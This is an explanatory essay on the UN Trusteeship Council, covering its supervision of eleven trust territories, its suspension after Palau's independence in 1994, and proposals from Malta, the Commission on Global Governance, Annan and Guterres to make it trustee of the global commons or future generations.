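# The suspended UN Trusteeship Council and proposals to make it trustee of the global commons

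## What the Trusteeship Council did and how it was suspended

The Trusteeship Council is one of the six principal organs of the United Nations. Between 1947 and 1994 it supervised the government of eleven territories, ten of them German colonies before the First World War, until each became independent, governed itself or joined a neighbouring state. The last, Palau in the western Pacific, became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Council suspended its operations a month later. The Council still exists under the UN Charter and has five members, two officers and a chamber in New York, but it has had no territory to supervise since Palau's independence.

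Some reformers want to abolish the Trusteeship Council, while others want to make it trustee of the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. A newer question is whether a similar body could hold advanced AI (systems at or beyond the most capable of 2026), or the wealth it produces, on behalf of humanity. Both trusteeship ideas borrow from the Council's original job.

### Trusts and trust territories

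In a private-law trust, one person, the trustee, holds property for the good of another, the beneficiary. Suppose a widow leaves a house to her ten-year-old son and names his aunt as trustee. The aunt has legal control of the house and can repair it, rent it out or perhaps sell it, but the money has to go to the boy. She also has to keep accounts and show them if someone acting for him asks. If she spends the rent on herself, a court can make her repay it and appoint another trustee. When the boy grows up, the house passes to him and the trust ends.

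The Charter's drafters applied this idea to government. When the UN was founded in 1945, 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers, according to the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2020). The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had already put former German and Ottoman lands under "mandates", by which a victorious power governed a territory and reported to the League. *Chapter XII* of the United Nations Charter replaced mandates with trusteeship. Each territory needed its own agreement, which named an "administering authority" to govern it. The aims in Article 76 included the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence". In the terms of a private trust, the administering authority was the trustee, the inhabitants were the beneficiaries, and the UN acted roughly as the court.

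The analogy with a private trust is loose. The inhabitants did not help negotiate the terms, which Article 79 left to "the states directly concerned", subject to a UN organ's approval. The same article required those states' consent to any later change, and nothing in Chapter XII let the UN dismiss an administering authority that governed badly. A private trustee owes loyalty only to the beneficiary, but an administering authority also had a duty to international peace and security, which comes first in Article 76's list of aims. Article 84 allowed it to use the territory's facilities and volunteers for that purpose.

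No state had to take part. Article 77 opened the system to League mandates, to territories taken from enemy states in the Second World War, and to any colony its ruler volunteered, though no ruler ever did. The UN ended up with ten former mandates and one territory taken from an enemy, Italian Somaliland, which Italy returned to administer. Britain administered Tanganyika and parts of Togoland and the Cameroons, France the other parts of those two, and Belgium Ruanda-Urundi. In the Pacific, New Zealand administered Western Samoa, Australia administered New Guinea and (jointly with Britain and New Zealand) Nauru, and the United States administered the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands. Article 81 also allowed the UN itself to serve as an administering authority, but it never did.

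### How the Council supervised

Articles 87 and 88 of the UN Charter set out the Council's powers. It wrote a questionnaire on the political, economic, social and educational advancement of each territory's inhabitants, which the administering authority answered in an annual report. It accepted petitions and examined them in consultation with the administering authority. It also sent missions to the territories on dates agreed with that authority. It could question, publish and recommend, but it could not order the administering authority to act.

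The most detailed account of these procedures is in the *Repertory of Practice*, a United Nations legal digest, and covers the Council's last years, when only the Pacific territory remained under trusteeship. Each year an American representative opened with a statement on developments there, and Palau's president or vice-president followed as a "special representative" of the administering authority. The Palauans spoke with some independence, pressing the United States to honour its commitments before the trusteeship ended. Council members then gave their views, and a small committee drafted conclusions for the Council to adopt and send to the Security Council.

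Over the same period, roughly 1988 to 1994, the Council examined 34 communications and 212 written petitions and heard 35 petitioners in person. They mostly raised conditions in the territory, its future, and claims for war damage. The Council heard these grievances in public but did not rule on them. It took note of the submissions and drew the petitioners' attention to the remarks that American representatives and Council members had made during the session.

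### Strategic areas and the Pacific islands

For ten of the eleven territories, the Council worked under the General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto. Article 82 allowed a trusteeship agreement to designate all or part of a territory as a "strategic area", and Article 83 gave the UN's functions in such areas to the Security Council, where China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision. Only the American agreement of 18 July 1947, which covered the Pacific territory, used this provision. The United States could therefore veto the Security Council's decisions on the territory it administered.

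The Trusteeship Council still did the everyday work, since Article 83 required the Security Council to use its help on political, economic, social and educational matters, "without prejudice to security considerations". No member of the Trusteeship Council had a veto, because Article 89 gives each member one vote and requires only a simple majority. The United Nations digest describes repeated Soviet complaints in the territory's last years that the United States was splitting it up in a "policy of dismemberment and annexation", and using Palau's dependence to push through an agreement with military clauses. Other members answered that the United States had tried to create a single state and failed, and that the division followed local wishes. The Council voted three to one in March 1989 to send a visiting mission to Palau, and four to one in January 1990 to send another to observe a plebiscite.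 The Soviet delegation objected both times but, without a veto, could not stop either mission.

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, with a combined force more than 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council in October 2026 (Tamil Guardian, *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests*, 2026). The great majority of the tests came after the trusteeship agreement of 1947. Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to halt them, and some travelled to New York in 1954 and 1956 to do so. The tests continued under Trusteeship Council resolutions 1082 and 1493, according to a 2026 statement by the Marshall Islands government. A claims tribunal in the islands later assessed more than $2.3 billion in personal injury and property damage, but the money ran short and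 no claimant has received full compensation.

The basic facts are damaging and not in doubt, though the Marshallese government is a party to this dispute and it is debatable how much the two resolutions authorised and how much they merely failed to prevent. The petition system worked as designed, in that the Marshallese complained and the Council heard them. But the Council had no means of stopping the trustee, a permanent member of the Security Council acting in a strategic area on what it regarded as a matter of national security.

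It is also hard to say how much credit the Council deserves for its successes. All eleven territories reached self-government or independence, alone or by joining a neighbour, but most colonies that had never been under trusteeship did too in the same decades. The Council's contribution is clearest where it supplied something the colonial power could not credibly supply itself, such as outside observers at a vote.

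### Why only five members remain

Article 86 of the United Nations Charter sets no fixed number of seats for the Trusteeship Council. Its members include every UN member that administers a trust territory and every permanent member of the Security Council that does not. The General Assembly elects enough other UN members, for three-year terms, to make the numbers of administering and non-administering members equal.

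The Assembly elects further members only if the administering members outnumber the permanent members without a trust territory, and it elects just enough to make up the difference.

| Period | Administering members (A) | Permanent members not administering (P) | Elected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 1947 | 6 (Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States) | 2 (China, Soviet Union) | 4 | 12 |
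| Late 1975 to 1994 | 1 (United States) | 4 (China, France, Soviet Union/Russia, United Kingdom) | 0 | 5 |
| Since October 1994 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

As territories became independent, their administrators dropped off the first list. Britain and France moved to the second because they were permanent members, while Australia, Belgium and New Zealand left the Council. Once the second list was longer than the first, elections could not restore the balance, because the Assembly can elect only members without trust territories. The elected seats therefore disappeared. The last change, in 1994, moved the United States from the first list to the second.

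The Council's all-permanent membership is therefore an unintended result of the Charter's membership formula. The Charter now requires it, and even a new trust territory would change it little. If Norway, for example, took one on, the Council would have six members, still none of them elected.

### Palau and the closing of the system

The Pacific territory split into four parts. In December 1990 the Security Council ended the trusteeship for the Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and the Northern Mariana Islands, leaving only Palau. Palau's government had negotiated a Compact of Free Association with the United States, which would provide defence and money while Palau governed itself. But Palau's constitution banned nuclear materials unless three quarters of voters agreed, and the Compact allowed for American ships that might carry them. In repeated plebiscites, a majority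 of voters supported the Compact, but never three quarters. In 1992 Palauans amended the constitution so that a simple majority would be enough.

On 9 November 1993, with a UN visiting mission watching, 68% of voters chose free association. The mission reported that the vote had been free and fair. On 25 May 1994 the Trusteeship Council adopted resolution 2199, in which it found that the United States had "satisfactorily discharged its obligations" and asked the two governments to settle on a date, on or about 1 October, for the Compact to take effect. At the same session it adopted resolution 2200, which changed its own rules of procedure. (The session ran over two days, and UN sources date this second resolution variously to 24 and 25 May.)

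The Compact took effect on 1 October 1994 and Palau became independent. The Trusteeship Council met once more, on 1 November (UN yearbook, *Trusteeship and decolonization*), and suspended its operations that day. On 10 November, the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 956 (1994)*, which determined that the trusteeship agreement no longer applied to Palau because its objectives had been "fully attained". Palau joined the UN in December.

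The Trusteeship Council stopped work nine days before the Security Council formally ended the last trusteeship. The gap mattered little because the Security Council based its finding on the Compact's entry into force on 1 October.

### What "suspended" means

The Charter has no procedure for suspending a principal organ. The Trusteeship Council suspended itself, using its power under Article 90 to adopt its own rules. The old rules required it to meet every year. Under resolution 2200, it meets "as and where occasion may require", as quoted by the Dag Hammarskjöld Library.

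According to the UN's page on the *Trusteeship Council*, the Council itself, its President, a majority of its members, the General Assembly or the Security Council can decide that it should meet. The Council could not have removed the majority's power to call a meeting, because Article 90 requires its rules to include it. A majority is now any three of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly's power to call a meeting gives other states a way to convene a body on which they have no seat.

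Chapters XII and XIII of the UN Charter remain in force and unamended. The Council can still receive reports, hear petitions and send missions, but there is no trust territory to which these powers could apply. A state could in principle still place a dependent territory under trusteeship. Article 78 excludes any territory that has become a UN member, so the system could not be used to run a member state whose government has collapsed.

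France, which held the Trusteeship Council's presidency at the time, defended this arrangement in the debate that followed the vote on resolution 956. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *3455th Meeting* (1994), the French ambassador, Jean-Bernard Mérimée, said that a Trusteeship Council with no duty to meet regularly would cost the UN a "negligible" amount. He argued that leaving its status alone meant "not closing any doors", so states should think twice before amending the Charter to end its legal existence. He said the Trusteeship Council remained an instrument that states could resort to if necessary.

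The other speakers that morning congratulated Palau and described the Council's task as complete. None of them argued for either keeping or abolishing the Council, though there were already calls to abolish it. France has proved right about the cost. The argument that suspension allows the Council to be used again is weaker than it sounds, because on a plain reading of the Charter it could be used only for more trust territories, and there has been no demand for those. To use the Council for anything else, states would have to decide that its mandate could be read more broadly, or amend the Charter after all.

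### What the Council does now

The Council elects its officers, but by custom Britain and France hold the presidency and vice-presidency and swap the posts at each election. UN Web TV's recording of a typical meeting, *Trusteeship Council, 72nd session, 1716th meeting* (15 December 2017), runs for two minutes and 58 seconds. The Council numbers its meetings consecutively, and the most recent on record, eight years later, was the 1720th, so it met four more times in those eight years.

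The Council's 1720th meeting was held on 12 December 2025, and the UN has published an automatic transcript of it under the Spanish title *Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (2025). James Kariuki of the United Kingdom chaired. The members adopted the agenda without comment and elected Jay Dharmadhikari of France President and Kariuki Vice-President by acclamation, as there were no other candidates. Under "other matters", normally the last item at such meetings, Kariuki mentioned a letter from the Marshall Islands received the previous afternoon, and proposed that the presidency consult the Marshallese delegation about its request. No member wished to speak. Kariuki adjourned the meeting without setting a date for the next one, which would be announced at least 30 days ahead.

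Kariuki did not describe the request, but the Marshallese government had publicly said what it wanted. In a speech to the General Assembly that September, President Hilda Heine had pointed to the Council's December meeting and asked the UN to acknowledge and apologise for the nuclear tests, according to a UN summary. PINA's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026) reports that she repeated the call a year later. A few days later, the UN human rights office backed it, recommending that the international community consider steps, through the Trusteeship Council, to acknowledge and apologise for the tests' effect on human rights.

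The request for an apology is minor compared with the proposals for the Council's future, but it is actual business that a former trust territory has put to the Council about the Council's own conduct. The Council could apologize by a majority vote at a meeting, without a Charter amendment or a new mandate. By October 2026, ten months after the letter, it had not done so.

### Global commons and common heritage

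Proposals to give the Council new work often use the term *global commons*, which means areas and natural systems outside any state's jurisdiction. These usually include the high seas, the deep seabed, the atmosphere and outer space. Some writers add Antarctica, where seven states claim territory but a 1959 treaty freezes the claims. The atmosphere fits the definition awkwardly because each country has jurisdiction over the air above it. People who call it a commons mean the atmosphere as a single system, whose composition every country's emissions alter. The term doesn't imply any particular set of rules. On the high seas, for example, the traditional rule is freedom of use, so a fleet may keep the fish it catches there.

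*Common heritage of mankind* is a legal principle that bars states from appropriating the areas and resources it covers and requires that any use of them benefit everyone. It entered international law largely because of Malta. In August 1967 the Maltese government asked the General Assembly to take up the future of the seabed beyond national limits, and on 1 November its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, made the case in a long speech. Pardo feared that the technically advanced states would soon divide the ocean floor among themselves, for its minerals and for military use. Malta proposed a treaty to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes, with the financial benefits going mainly to poor countries, and an international agency to take jurisdiction over it "as a trustee for all countries". The General Assembly declared the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind in 1970, and the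 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the principle binding on the states that joined. A 1979 agreement, which few states have accepted, extends the principle to the Moon. Most of the global commons, including the atmosphere and the fish of the high seas, have never had this status.

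## The case for making the Council trustee of the global commons

Malta brought the common heritage principle to the UN in 1967, and in the 1990s its government became the main promoter of having the Trusteeship Council look after the global commons. An independent commission and two UN secretaries-general later made their own proposals. The proposals differ over what the Council would hold in trust, who would sit on it, and whether it would make decisions, coordinate other bodies or only give advice.

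### Guido de Marco's proposal

Guido de Marco, Malta's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, was President of the General Assembly for its 45th session (September 1990 to September 1991). In his closing statement he proposed that the Trusteeship Council, "in addition to its role under the Charter", should hold in trust humanity's common heritage and common concerns. De Marco (1999) repeated his original list of these in *A Renewed Trusteeship Council*, a lecture he gave as President of Malta: the environment, zones outside any state's territory, the resources of the sea and seabed, the climate, and the rights of future generations.

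UN sources disagree about the year of de Marco's proposal. The record of the United Nations' *68th plenary meeting* (1995) covers the Assembly's debate on the idea that November. In it, the Afghan delegate dated the proposal to 1990, while Malta's ambassador, Joseph Cassar, implied 1991 at one point in his speech and said 1990 at another. The correct date is 16 September 1991, the date de Marco himself gave. His statement is in the record of the session's 82nd meeting (A/45/PV.82), which Cassar cited as the closing address. That session opened in September 1990 and closed a year later. De Marco had already been presenting the idea for five months, in lectures that began in Genoa on 12 April 1991 and continued in Moscow, Beijing, Turin and Prague.

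The proposal grew out of an earlier failure, which Cassar (1995) described in a letter to the UN, *Examen du rôle du Conseil de tutelle*. In 1988 Malta had helped bring climate change before the General Assembly, which declared it a "common concern" of mankind. The next year Malta asked the Assembly to consider environmental protection in all areas outside national territory. A working group discussed a draft resolution, but the Assembly took no action on it. De Marco then turned to the Trusteeship Council, which already existed.

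A "common concern" is weaker than common heritage. It means every state has a legitimate interest in a problem and should cooperate on it, but does not stop anyone from appropriating a resource or require anyone to share the profits. Naming both allowed de Marco to include the climate, which has never had common heritage status.

De Marco told his audience in Genoa that the Council needed only a slight reorientation, but his proposal required a larger change. In the private trust described earlier, the aunt has legal control of the house. Nobody has legal control of the atmosphere, and de Marco did not explain how the Council would acquire it. Even under the original system, the Council held nothing itself and only supervised the authorities that governed the trust territories. De Marco also did not say who would sit on the Council or what it could do if a state damaged something in its care.

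Even so, some members of the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, supported the idea later in 1991. While discussing environmental damage outside national borders, they suggested widening the Council's mandate to cover the protection of the planet's resources.

### What Malta asked for in 1995

In 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended abolishing the Council. Malta wanted governments to consider the alternatives first, and in a letter dated 2 June 1995 Cassar asked the General Assembly to put the Council's role on its agenda.

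Under the more detailed proposal in an appendix to the letter, the Council would watch over the common heritage on behalf of future generations, monitor how states applied the conventions that dealt with it, and coordinate the international bodies already at work. Cassar's examples of these bodies were the UN's scientific panel on climate change, its environment and development programmes, its Commission on Sustainable Development, and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed.

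Malta also wanted the Council to help protect people in countries where the state had collapsed, a topical concern in the years of the Somalia and Rwanda crises. Afghanistan, which supported Malta, suggested that the Council also study the danger of genocide. A role in collapsed states has little to do with the commons, and it conflicts with Article 78, which keeps the territory of UN members out of the trusteeship system. De Marco returned to the idea in a 1997 book written with Michael Bartolo, a Maltese ambassador. The idea probably hurt the main proposal, because a body that might take charge of failed states would alarm governments that did not object to protecting the seabed.

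By November 1995 Malta was mainly emphasizing coordination, which Cassar told the Assembly was "the primary objective behind the proposal". Italy, which thought the plan deserved close attention, understood it as giving the Council power to coordinate the conventions on the commons. Cassar did not explain in his letter or his speech what would happen if an agency or a treaty conference ignored the Council. Malta also chose not to press for a decision. In its draft resolution, it asked the Secretary-General only to collect governments' views on whether to enhance the Council, abolish it or leave it unchanged.

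The letter described the Council's existing membership and did not propose changing it. Without an amendment to Article 86, the trustees of the global commons would have been the five permanent members of the Security Council, three of which are among today's four largest national emitters of carbon dioxide. In an otherwise friendly reply the following year, Sweden pointed out that a reconstituted Council would need a new membership.

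### Malta's argument

Malta explained its reasoning most fully in May 1996, in its reply to the Secretary-General's request for views. The reply appears in the United Nations' *Examen del papel del Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (1996). Malta also sent all member states a memorandum in English that month, and de Marco quoted from it in his lecture.

The argument starts with preventing conflict. According to Malta, trusteeship had put territories under international supervision before rival claims to them could lead to a clash. The same method could work for other contested areas, because states would have less to fight over if such an area became "the responsibility of the international community as a whole", in the memorandum's words, than if they left it to unrestrained competition.

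This is plausible, but Malta gave no example of a conflict that trusteeship had averted. Most trust territories were former mandates that stayed under the same rulers after 1945, so there was little dispute to settle. The Pacific islands are a better example, because the United States had captured them from Japan and might have annexed them. Trusteeship gave American control a legal form that the other powers accepted, though it did not stop the nuclear tests. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty would have been a stronger precedent, since it froze competing claims, but its members manage the arrangement themselves, without supervision by any UN organ.

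Malta next argued that states had already accepted shared responsibility in several fields, such as the seabed and the climate, and had created agencies to look after them under separate conventions. The memorandum called these agencies "the administrators of these new trust territories". On this analogy, the Council would supervise the Seabed Authority as it had once supervised Belgium's administration of Ruanda-Urundi. Malta did not want to replace the agencies, which it described as the backbone of any progress.

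The analogy gives the Council a clearer role than de Marco's phrase "hold in trust". But Belgium had signed a trusteeship agreement that obliged it to report to the UN and answer the Council's questions. The Seabed Authority answers to the parties to the Law of the Sea Convention and has no duty to report to the Council. The other commons have no administrator for the Council to supervise. The climate convention, for instance, has a secretariat and a yearly conference, but no agency that governs the atmosphere or can order a country to cut its emissions.

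Malta complained that nobody coordinated the existing agencies. In a 1994 lecture quoted in Cassar's appendix, De Marco said that they worked independently although a change at one point in the system affected all the rest. For example, a company might want to scatter iron over the open ocean to feed algae, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. Climate officials might welcome this, while the bodies that deal with dumping, fisheries and marine life might each see a different hazard. None of them has the job of weighing the benefit against all the hazards. Malta wanted states to do that in the Council.

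The need for coordination is the best-supported part of the case. Cassar told the Assembly that most governments Malta had consulted agreed on this need, including most of those that did not want the Trusteeship Council to do the coordinating. He was reporting private talks about his own government's plan, but the public debate partly supports his account. New Zealand, which wanted the Council abolished, agreed that the UN's environmental machinery needed a full review.

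Malta argued that the Trusteeship Council should be the coordinator because the Charter makes each principal organ the guardian of certain principles, and the Council's are trust and common responsibility. Malta reasoned that these principles still apply after particular territories become independent, so the organ that guards them should remain. De Marco said that abolishing a principal organ would upset the balance of the Charter and was "not mere institutional pruning".

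This last claim is the weakest of the four, though much depends on it. Chapter XIII of the Charter lets the Council issue a questionnaire, examine petitions and send visiting missions, all for trust territories, and does not mention trust as a general principle. A government could agree with Malta about conflict, treaties and coordination and still prefer a new body, or the Economic and Social Council, which the Charter already empowers to coordinate the UN's specialised agencies.

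The Trusteeship Council had one practical attraction, which was that it already existed as a principal organ. De Marco and Bartolo wanted states to "reinterpret extensively" its mandate, which suggests they hoped to get much of what they wanted without a Charter amendment. The United States, however, held in 1996 that the new role would require a major amendment. The wording of Chapters XII and XIII makes the American reading easier to defend.

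### Stronger versions from outside government

Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a scholar of ocean law who had worked with Arvid Pardo, supported Malta's proposal. In a mid-1990s book, she redrafted Article 88 of the UN Charter, which covers the Council's questionnaire. Her draft, as De Marco quotes it, has the Council "hold in sacred trust the principle of the common heritage of mankind". The League of Nations Covenant used the phrase "sacred trust" for the mandates, and the UN Charter uses it for colonies.

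Under this draft, the Council would monitor compliance with the principle in the oceans, outer space, the atmosphere and Antarctica, and report any infringement to the General Assembly. It would also deliberate on wider matters of common concern and make recommendations to the institutions responsible. It would act as "the conscience of the United Nations" and the guardian of future generations. The draft does not specify the Council's membership, which is covered by Article 86.

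Mann Borgese's proposal was more precise than Malta's. Her Council would hold the principle of common heritage in trust, not the commons themselves, which avoids the question of how a UN organ could possess the air. Its powers to monitor, report and recommend would be close to those the Council once had over trust territories. But states can comply only with rules that apply to them, and the common heritage principle covers little beyond the deep seabed. Elsewhere, the Council would have nothing to report until states extended the principle.

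The Commission on Global Governance was an independent group led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, and Shridath Ramphal, a former Commonwealth secretary-general. In 1995 it proposed that the Council exercise trusteeship over the global commons "in the collective interest of humanity including future generations". It defined the commons as the atmosphere, outer space, the oceans beyond national jurisdiction, and the related environment and life-support systems. It reasoned that since no state alone could exercise sovereignty over these areas, the nations of the world should act as trustees collectively, and a principal organ of the UN should administer the commons for them.

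De Marco described the Commission's plan as an adoption of the Maltese proposal, but the Commission wanted the Council to administer the commons, which is a bigger job than coordinating. A Council with that role would need oversight, presumably from the General Assembly. The Commission's definition of the commons was also broad enough to raise questions of sovereignty. Rainforests, for example, are arguably part of the planet's life-support system, but they grow inside countries that regard them as their own.

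The proposal fitted the Commission on Global Governance's general approach to reform, which favoured making better use of what the Charter already contained. The chapter on the UN in its report, *Our Global Neighborhood*, calls for "more remodelling and refurbishment than tearing down and rebuilding". The same chapter attributes the UN's greatest failings to its members' conduct rather than its structure. If that is right, a new mandate for the Council would achieve little unless governments also behaved differently, because those that resisted limits on their fishing or emissions elsewhere would resist them in the Council too.

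Supporters answer that senior people pay too little attention to the commons. Gautam, who spent a whole career at the UN, was drawn to the Commission's version as a way to make the organisation deal with the commons systematically at the highest policy level (*Ensuring United Nations Trusteeship of the Global Commons*). A principal organ could plausibly do this because it would have a fixed place in the UN and could keep a subject on the agenda after a summit had ended.

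### The legal argument for a trustee

Malta argued mainly from peace and efficiency, while Klaus Bosselmann, a law professor at Auckland University, argues from a gap in the law. He says the atmosphere currently has no legal status and everyone treats it as an open-access resource, with property owners filling the gap by exercising their own rights. He thinks people should take the Earth rather than the state as their common point of reference, and concludes that states can and must accept fiduciary duties for the global commons, meaning duties to manage them for the benefit of others.

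This explains why a commons might need a trustee, since without one nobody has the specific job of objecting when others use it up. It does less to show who the trustee should be. Governments could accept fiduciary duties in a climate treaty or in their own constitutions, and a court could enforce them, without any change at the UN. Bosselmann's conclusion supports reviving the Trusteeship Council only if states also need a single political body to answer to.

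Some international lawyers argue that making the Council trustee of the global commons would continue its original purpose. In their view, certain places need special care, which the League of Nations and then the UN provided by treating the mandates and trust territories as a sacred trust. They say the global commons need such care now, and a revived Council would provide it as guardian of both common heritage and common concerns.

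Under both kinds of trust, powerful states must account for what they do with something that is not theirs. But the original trusteeships ended once the inhabitants could govern themselves, whereas a trusteeship over the commons would be permanent, with no final handover by which to judge the trustees. The inhabitants of a trust territory could also petition the Council, as the Marshallese did. The beneficiaries of the commons, by contrast, are everyone alive and everyone yet to be born. The states on the Council would also be among the heaviest users of what they were guarding.

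### Kofi Annan's forum

Kofi Annan adopted the idea in his first year as Secretary-General, in *Renewing the United Nations* (United Nations, 1997), a reform programme issued on 14 July. He proposed to turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum where governments would exercise "collective trusteeship" over the global environment and shared areas such as the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The forum would also link the UN with civil society, because these problems needed the help of companies and voluntary groups as well as governments.

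De Marco wanted the Council itself to hold the commons in trust. In Annan's wording, the member states are the trustees and the Council is where they meet. That suggests a Council with many more members than the five permanent ones, but Annan did not say how many seats there would be, how states would fill them, or whether civil society would have a vote.

Annan explained his thinking further in the United Nations note *A new concept of trusteeship* (31 March 1998). Governments had set up many environmental bodies and treaties, especially after the 1992 Rio conference, but Annan thought they still lacked a "high-level deliberative forum" that could take a long view of global trends and offer policy guidance. He thought a new high-level council could fill this gap if it had a well-defined mandate and did not overlap or conflict with existing bodies. The note is barely a page long, and Annan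 left the details to a task force under the head of the UN Environment Programme.

Annan's view of the problem is close to Malta's, but the condition that the council avoid overlaps rules out most of what Malta proposed. To coordinate the Seabed Authority and the climate convention, a council would have to take up matters that already belong to them and sometimes tell them to act differently. If it had to avoid every overlap and conflict, it could do little more than discuss what they leave out. It is also unclear from Annan's phrase "a new high-level council" whether he still meant the Trusteeship Council or had begun to think of a separate body, and his reasoning would support either.

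### António Guterres and future generations

By July 2021, according to Inter Press Service, people at the UN were again talking about giving the Council a role in protecting the environment or future generations. Secretary-General António Guterres formally suggested this in September in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on reforming international cooperation. In paragraph 125, he invited states to consider making the Council available as a "multi-stakeholder body", and especially as "a deliberative forum to act on behalf of succeeding generations".

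Guterres's version covers more than the commons. The Council could advise on governing them over the long term, delivering global public goods (benefits open to everyone, such as the control of epidemics) and managing global risks. De Marco had included the rights of future generations among the things to be held in trust, but Guterres made future people the main beneficiaries of the whole arrangement.

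A good argument for making the Council trustee of the global commons is that it could speak for future generations. They will live with a depleted ocean or a hotter climate, but they have no vote and no ambassador, and governments that face elections every few years have reason to neglect them. The Council could at least put their interests on record. But people who have not been born can't say whether their trustee is serving them well, whereas Palau's representatives could press the United States in the Council to keep its promises. Someone alive today would have to decide what future generations want, and each government could claim that they would want the policy it already preferred.

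The word "multi-stakeholder" implies that people other than diplomats would take part. Elsewhere in the report, Guterres says parliaments, cities, universities, businesses and civil society should have a voice in international decisions. Under Article 86, only UN member states can belong to the Trusteeship Council, so these groups could at most attend as guests unless states amended the Charter. Guterres did not propose an amendment or a list of members, and he began the paragraph by acknowledging that decisions about the principal organs were for states to make.

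He also had other plans for future generations, including a special envoy to represent them across the UN and a "Futures Lab" to improve long-term forecasting. An analyst interviewed by Inter Press Service that July thought an envoy was more likely than a new role for the Council, because the Secretary-General could appoint an envoy without the General Assembly, while changing the Council's role might require the Assembly to act.

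Some supporters have asked for more than Guterres did. The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* endorses paragraph 125 but calls for a Charter amendment under which the Council would "act as trustee for and in the best interests of future generations". That would restore the legal duty that Guterres's advisory forum lacks. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons*, which followed his report, describes a Council that would also be trustee of global public goods, including digital access and opportunity. It is hard to see what trusteeship would mean for digital access, since it is a service that someone has to build and pay for, not an existing resource like an ocean that a trustee can protect from overuse.

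### From guardian to forum

| Version | What the Council would look after | Who would sit | What the Council would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Marco, 1991 | Common heritage and common concerns, including the climate | Not specified | Hold them in trust, by means not specified |
| Malta, 1995–96 | The same, through existing conventions | No change proposed, which leaves the five permanent members | Monitor the conventions and coordinate the agencies |
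| Mann Borgese, mid-1990s | The common heritage principle | Not covered in her Article 88 | Monitor, report infringements and recommend |
| Commission on Global Governance, 1995 | The global commons and related life-support systems | States, acting collectively | Administer the commons |
| Annan, 1997–98 | The global environment and common areas | Member states, with links to civil society | Deliberate and give policy guidance |
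| Guterres, 2021 | The interests of succeeding generations | A mix of governments and others | Deliberate and advise |

The Council proposed by the Commission would have been stronger than Malta's, but after 1995 UN leaders proposed giving it less and less authority over a wider and wider range of subjects. Each reduction made the idea easier to accept, since Annan's version would not interfere with existing agencies and Guterres's would not bind anyone.

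Each reduction also weakened the reason for using the Trusteeship Council. Malta had some grounds for wanting a principal organ, because a body that supervises other agencies needs rank, but an advisory forum does not need it. The General Assembly can create a forum by ordinary resolution as a subsidiary organ, meaning a body that a principal organ sets up without amending the Charter. It can also choose the forum's members and invite whomever it likes.

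The forum Guterres proposed in 2021 would also be weaker than the Council was in its working years. The Council used questionnaires, petitions and visiting missions to scrutinize administering states, such as Belgium in Ruanda-Urundi. Guterres proposed nothing similar for the commons, so a state that overfished the high seas would face less scrutiny than those states did.

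## The case for abolishing the Council or leaving it dormant

Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended abolishing the Trusteeship Council in his annual report for 1994, written shortly before Palau's independence completed the Council's work. He noted that under its new rules the Council would soon meet only when needed, but said the General Assembly should still "proceed with steps to eliminate the organ" under Article 108, which sets out how to amend the Charter.

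He did not explain why suspension was not enough. He may have been thinking of money, because elsewhere in the report he said the UN was so short of funds that he had stopped all evening, night and weekend meetings except emergency ones. Governments gave fuller arguments over the next two years. Some agreed with him and some with Malta, while Norway saw little point in amending the Charter to remove an inactive body.

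### The 1996 replies

Malta's campaign led the General Assembly to ask governments what they wanted. The United Nations' *Review of the Role of the Trusteeship Council* (1995), adopted as resolution 50/55 on 11 December 1995, took no side and requested written comments by 31 May 1996. Nineteen governments had answered by 21 June, and their replies, which the United Nations published in August, are the best evidence of what governments thought.

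| Position | Governments |
| --- | --- |
| End the Council (11) | Antigua and Barbuda, Belarus, Colombia, Ecuador, Iceland, Jamaica, Malaysia, New Zealand, United Arab Emirates, United States, Zimbabwe |
| Keep it or consider a new role (7) | Italy, Lesotho, Malta, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Leave it in place with fewer meetings and reports (1) | Norway |

Nine governments asked for the Council to be abolished, while Colombia and Antigua and Barbuda said they saw no reason to keep it.

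The other seven had less in common. Only Lesotho, Nicaragua and Malta, which had proposed the new role, firmly supported making the Council responsible for the common heritage of mankind. Italy thought this suited the Council's founding principles and deserved consideration. Pakistan wanted the Council to remain a principal organ but left its future work to a debate in the Assembly, and Slovenia also asked for a thorough debate. Sweden liked the idea of a UN body for the global commons but said it could be either a principal or a subsidiary organ, which was compatible with abolishing the Council.

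Only 19 of the UN's 185 members at the time replied, and they were not a representative sample. The United States was the only permanent member of the Security Council to reply. None of the states that had emerged from trust territories did, although they had the most direct experience of the Council. Abolition was the more popular choice among the governments that replied, but there were too few replies to establish whether a majority of the Assembly supported it. The fact that the other 166 members did not reply suggests that few governments thought the question urgent.

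### The task is complete

Most of the eleven gave the same main reason, which was that the Council had finished its work. Jamaica explained that the Council existed to supervise the trust territories and make sure that their administering authorities prepared them for self-government or independence. All the territories had since achieved one or the other, so Jamaica thought the Assembly should abolish the Council. Colombia described the Council's achievements as among the UN's greatest sources of pride and saw closing it as a mark of success.

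The comparison with a private trust supports this view. Even if the aunt in the earlier example looked after her nephew's house well, that does not make her the trustee of another person's house.

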